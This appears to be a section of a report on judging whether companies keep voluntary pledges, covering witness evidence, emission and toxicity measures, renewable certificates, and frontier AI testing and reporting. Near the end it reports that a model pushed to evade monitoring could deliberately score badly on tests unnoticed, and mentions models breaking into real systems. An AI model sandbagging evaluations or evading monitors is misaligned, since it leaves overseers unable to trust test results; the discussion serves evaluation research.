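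Most of these sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge how much each person knew or whether they had a grievance. Staff who are satisfied with the testing have little reason to call a journalist, while others may keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leaks can't show how common rushed testing is, but they are more useful for establishing particular facts. In the GPT-4o case, someone speaking for the testing team confirmed that the tests had taken a week, but said this had been long enough to complete them. When a company and its critics agree on a fact, it is probably true. Here they still disagree about whether a week was enough.

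### When several accounts agree

Agreement is worth more when the witnesses are independent. The reasoning can be written as:

odds after hearing the witnesses = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is how many times likelier a witness is to credit the pledge if it really made the difference than if it didn't. Suppose the odds start at even and each witness is twice as likely to credit the pledge when the credit is deserved:

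| Who credits the pledge | Odds that it made the difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One witness | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three independent witnesses | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three colleagues repeating the same company line | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The three colleagues add no evidence to the first witness's account, because they would all give the same answer whether or not it was true. Witnesses with opposing interests are especially valuable because they are unlikely to share a reason for making the same mistake.

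Before their experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues heard from regulators, auditors and plants that the audits were unreliable. The plants had a motive to exaggerate, because the industry had tried to get the courts to abolish the audits. The regulator had one too, because unreliable audits were a good excuse for not acting on them. But the auditors were criticising their own trade, and they agreed with the plants that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than the required work would cost. The repeat readings later confirmed that the audits were unreliable and showed, as the interviews could not, that 29% of readings were falsely reported as within the limit.

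Interviews could help establish whether the Seoul pledge caused Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to write their safety frameworks or only affected when they published them, which publication dates left unclear. An interviewer could ask when work on the framework began, who approved the staff for it, what the company had planned before May 2024, and which tests it added or dropped because of the pledge. Asking only whether the pledge had mattered would reveal little. The British officials who negotiated the pledge could answer some of the same questions separately. Matching answers from the officials and the companies' engineers, supported by a dated draft or budget request, would be much better evidence that the pledge had an effect than anything now public.

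## How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Even with full access to a company, an evaluator has to decide what to measure. The same conduct can count as keeping a pledge under one reasonable measure and breaking it under another.

### Total emissions and emissions per euro

Suppose a steelmaker pledges to cut its carbon emissions by 20% but doesn't specify total emissions. It then changes nothing at its mill, while the price of steel rises by a quarter. These figures are invented:

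| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel sold | 1 million tonnes | 1 million tonnes | 0 |
| Price per tonne | €600 | €750 | +25% |
| Revenue | €600 million | €750 million | +25% |
| Total emissions | 1.8 million tonnes | 1.8 million tonnes | 0 |
| Emissions per tonne of steel | 1.8 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes | 0 |
| Emissions per million euros of revenue | 3,000 tonnes | 2,400 tonnes | −20% |

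If the steelmaker reports emissions relative to revenue, it has kept its pledge, although it emits as much as before. That measure is emissions / (price × quantity sold), so if prices rise by a fraction g and nothing else changes, it falls by g / (1 + g). Ordinary inflation can be enough to meet the pledge. At 3% a year, prices rise by 34% in a decade, which lowers the measure by 26% unless the company adjusts for inflation.

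Emissions per tonne of steel, the kind of measure Dietz and Hastreiter used for some companies, don't change with prices, but they can also mislead. If the steelmaker emits 20% less per tonne and sells 50% more steel, its total emissions rise by 20%. Warming depends on total emissions, so they are usually the better measure for a climate pledge. The exception is when a company grows by replacing dirtier competitors, because world emissions may fall while its own rise.

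The total for a single target year also leaves out what the company emitted in earlier years. Suppose two companies each emit 10 million tonnes in 2025 and promise to reach zero by 2050. One cuts steadily and emits 125 million tonnes over the period, while the other makes no cuts until 2050 and emits 250 million. Both meet the target, but warming depends on cumulative emissions, as Dietz and Hastreiter point out, so the company that waited contributes about twice as much warming.

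### Pounds of chemicals and their toxicity

The 33/50 Program set its goals in pounds, adding together 17 chemicals that differed greatly in toxicity. They included both mercury and toluene, a common paint solvent. A researcher who wants to measure harm can instead multiply the pounds of each chemical by a weight for its toxicity. Both the quantities and the weights in this example are invented:

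| | Toxicity weight | Pounds before | Pounds after | Weighted total before | Weighted total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toluene | 1 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Mercury | 5,000 | 100 | 150 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Both | | 100,100 | 50,150 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

The factory has halved its releases in pounds, but its toxicity-weighted releases have risen by a third.

Total pounds released are easier to check than totals weighted by toxicity, because choosing the weights requires judgement. Somebody has to decide how many pounds of a lung irritant are as bad as one pound of a chemical that damages the brain. Harm also depends on exposure, so the same release matters more beside a school than in a remote landfill. If a company passes under one reasonable set of weights and fails under another, a researcher should report both results.

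### Emissions with and without renewable energy certificates

A renewable power producer can receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The company that buys the certificate can count a megawatt-hour of its own electricity as renewable, even though its supply hasn't changed.

Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or 40,000 tonnes in total. It buys certificates for 60,000 megawatt-hours from a hydroelectric dam built decades ago. It can now report emissions of 16,000 tonnes, a cut of 60%. But the dam would have produced the same electricity anyway, so no power station burns less coal.

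Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, examined 115 companies whose climate targets had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership that checks targets against the goals of the Paris Agreement. From 2015 to 2019, most of the cuts these companies reported in emissions from purchased energy came from renewable energy certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*.

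The real cut was closer to 10%, which barely fits the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C (Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*). Certificates accounted for most of the reported cut, so the companies must have reported a cut of more than 20%. Bloomberg's *Companies' Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports the researchers' estimate that 42% of the cuts companies have pledged in these emissions won't be real unless accounting methods change.

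Buying certificates can add renewable power, for example if a long-term contract to buy them helps a developer borrow the money for a new wind farm. Stricter rules would therefore help some companies and hurt others. *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets* (2025) found that a small group of companies had replaced doubtful certificates with valid ones and would do better under such rules. The Science Based Targets initiative told Bloomberg that the problem went beyond its own programme and that the best solution was to revise the accounting rules for everyone.

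### A ladder of measures for capability testing

The AI testing pledges leave even more room for choice. "The company tests its models" could mean that it has published a policy, or that it would hold back a model if the results were bad. The following ladder runs roughly from the easiest measure to satisfy to the hardest:

| Measure | What evidence would show it | Does the public have it? |
|---|---|---|
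| A safety framework exists | The published document | Yes |
| Somebody ran a test | Test logs, or confirmation from an outside tester | Usually only the developer's account |
| The test came before release or internal use | Dated logs, and the date when staff began using the model | Release dates, but rarely the other dates |
| The tests covered the promised risks | A list of tests that readers can compare with the pledge | Mostly, for developers that publish detailed reports |
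| Elicitation was adequate | A full account of the methods, and a second team that tried hard and got no higher score | Part of the account, but rarely a second result |
| The developer reported the result in checkable detail | Sample questions, scoring rules, human scores and margins of error | In part |
| The result could change the release decision | A threshold set before the test, and a record of what managers did with the result | Seldom |

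A company can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the contents of twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies would pass if the measure were whether they had published a framework, but their scores for content ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

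These scores don't measure whether companies kept their pledges, because Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies wrote rather than what they did, and the companies never promised to meet the standards of nuclear power stations. The study's most useful finding for evaluators is that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether a company kept its commitment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

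### A reporting standard for biological and chemical tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting capability tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

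- what threat the test is relevant to, and what score would raise or rule out concern
- how the testers built and scored the test
- which version of the model they tested, and how they drew out its abilities
- how well the model did, with margins of error
- how well human experts or another comparison group did
- what the developer concluded, and what result would have shown that conclusion to be wrong

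The standard rates reporting, not testing. A developer could describe a poor test perfectly and get full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard did and were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers combined some of the criteria, leaving 23. Of these, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have changed its conclusion.

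The omissions can change what a reader concludes about a model. OpenAI's report on o3 included a virology test from SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks from AI. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer from several choices. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to identify every right answer:

| Version of the virology test | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
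|---|---|---|
| Pick one right answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every right answer | 35% | 44% |

OpenAI's o3 appeared no more capable than its predecessor on the easier version but was clearly better on the harder one. Anyone who relied on the o3 report would have missed this improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after that report, so OpenAI wasn't avoiding an established standard. The two sets of questions also differed slightly.

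Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat them on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the virology test. Even so, comparing the model with experts would give a reader a very different view of the risk than comparing it with earlier Gemini models.

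### GPT-5.5 on each measure

The Future of Life Institute collected enough detail about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, to try the whole ladder on one system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests:

| Measure | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework exists | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes |
| Somebody ran a test | OpenAI's results, and separate work by outside testers | Yes |
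| The test came before release | Tests of pre-release versions and of the version that OpenAI released | Yes |
| The test came before internal use | Outside testers finished after broad internal use, and OpenAI's own test dates are unclear | No for the outside tests, unknown for the rest |
| The tests covered the promised risks | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others | Mostly |
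| Elicitation was adequate | Tools, repeated attempts and versions that refuse less often | Good signs, but no proof |
| The developer reported the result in checkable detail | Numbers of questions and expert scores for several tests | Partly |
| The result could change the release decision | Some thresholds set in advance, with safeguards attached to the ratings | Plausibly |

The evidence that testing took place is unusually strong because some of it comes from outside OpenAI. SecureBio published its own report on its pre-release assessment of the model.

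Coverage is harder to judge. The White House pledge lists radiological risks and a model's ability to copy itself. The Future of Life Institute has no category for radiological tests, so its evidence can't show whether companies ran them. OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the autonomy to copy itself out of the company's systems, but the institute's summary doesn't list a specific test for this.

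The elicitation methods included several that researchers recommend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three ways to make tests less likely to understate a model's abilities: using a version without trained refusals, giving the model tools, and making small changes to its internal workings. OpenAI gave the model tools and let outside testers use versions that refused less often. The institute's summary doesn't mention the third method.

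The number of attempts also matters. If a model has a chance p of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single attempt succeeds at least once in 12 attempts 93% of the time. OpenAI reported the success rate within 12 attempts for one set of hacking challenges, but the single-attempt rate for another test, which used real software flaws. Since a real attacker can usually try again, a single-attempt score can make a model look much safer than it is.

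A still more realistic measure is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one from March 2026 that compared novices using several leading models with novices who had only internet search on biosecurity tasks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 doesn't mention such a trial, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had run two for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

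The card gives good detail in places. For example, OpenAI gave the number of questions in one laboratory test (108) and compared the model with 19 people with PhDs. But OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include about outside testers' work, and those testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests.

### Did the result affect the release?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and cyber risks, a rating that requires safeguards but is below "Critical". For biological risks, it had set numerical thresholds in advance for the tests most relevant to a Critical rating, and the model scored below them. Setting thresholds in advance is better than deciding what a score means after seeing it, but the result doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the model had scored higher.

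GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a better test of that. Before the release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating, based on recent tests and expert assessments. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model reached that level and lists what changed inside the company. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, paused work that didn't meet the new safeguards, and introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it. Those tests check how a model behaves, not what it can do. OpenAI also planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, according to its *Path to Astra*.

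The cyber results therefore seem to have affected how OpenAI released Astra, but not whether it released it. They weren't the only influence, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI might also have limited access to such a model without any framework, and only records of its internal discussions could show whether it would have.

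Another example is a model that Anthropic released in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the widely available form, Claude Fable 5, had filters that passed certain biological and cyber requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic judged that the underlying model, Mythos 5, did not cross its threshold for helping to make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When a threshold is defined in words, the same evidence can count as a pass or a fail.

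### Why developers withhold details

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. A reader could learn from a detailed biological test how to make a weapon, or which steps a model is most helpful with. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then score well because they were trained on the answers. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a test's quality or compare it with other tests.

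These reasons apply to some details much more than others. A full set of questions about making a pathogen should stay private, but the number of questions, the margin of error, the experts' scores and the test dates would help an attacker very little. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described one private test as 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary.

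When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The public would still have to trust the independent body, but would no longer have to rely on the developer alone. The statement should specify what the body checked, because "we saw the test questions" is a much weaker assurance than "we repeated the test and got the same result".

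### When the measure becomes the target

Any measure becomes less reliable once companies have a reason to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If evaluators reward detailed reports, companies may publish longer ones without testing any better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than 110 pages. That length may reflect real work, but few readers can check it all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a system that collects published test results and rates how complete the reporting is. It warns that developers may treat a high rating as proof of good testing, even though the rating covers only the documentation.

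Counting tests would create a different problem, because a developer could choose tests whose results are unlikely to raise concern. A new model can look no more dangerous than the last one if the test is too easy, as happened with o3 (though not deliberately, as far as anyone knows), and any model can look safe if the test is too hard. Developers can also get low scores by reporting results only for versions with the safeguards switched on, which McCaslin and colleagues list among existing problems with reporting.

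They also cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. With AI, the model itself could distort a test, even if the developer is honest. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. That doesn't show Astra does this without being told to. But if a future model did, its developer could run every promised test in good faith and still publish scores that were much too low.

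Evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping some questions secret, changing them regularly and letting an outsider choose the tests. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 350 virology questions that SecureBio had kept private. But the public can't check secret questions, which makes the test hard to verify. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some old questions, and have an independent group hold the current ones.

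### Why the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence

A company could do well on every measure without showing that its model is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do but don't directly measure the risk it poses. Measuring the harm itself instead works badly for harms that are rare and severe.

Suppose good testing would reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through five years without one would be 95% with good testing and 90% without it, so five quiet years would be only about 1.05 times as likely if the testing was good. Someone who initially thought the testing was equally likely to be good or useless should end up 51% confident that it was good.

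A short record also can't rule out a high risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 63%, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years without one. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% by the same standard would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. These figures assume the risk stays the same, but AI models have become much more capable since the first pledges in 2023.

Airlines became safer partly by studying crashes and fixing what caused them. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. Waiting for a catastrophe to find out whether the tests were good enough would defeat their purpose.

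Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. The cybersecurity tests in which models broke into real systems showed specific weaknesses that developers could fix before anything worse happened. But the number of known near misses depends on how hard a company looks. A developer may find several if it searches millions of test records, but will report none if it never looks. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests of Astra, acknowledging that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Developers that report near misses should therefore also report how many records they searched and how.
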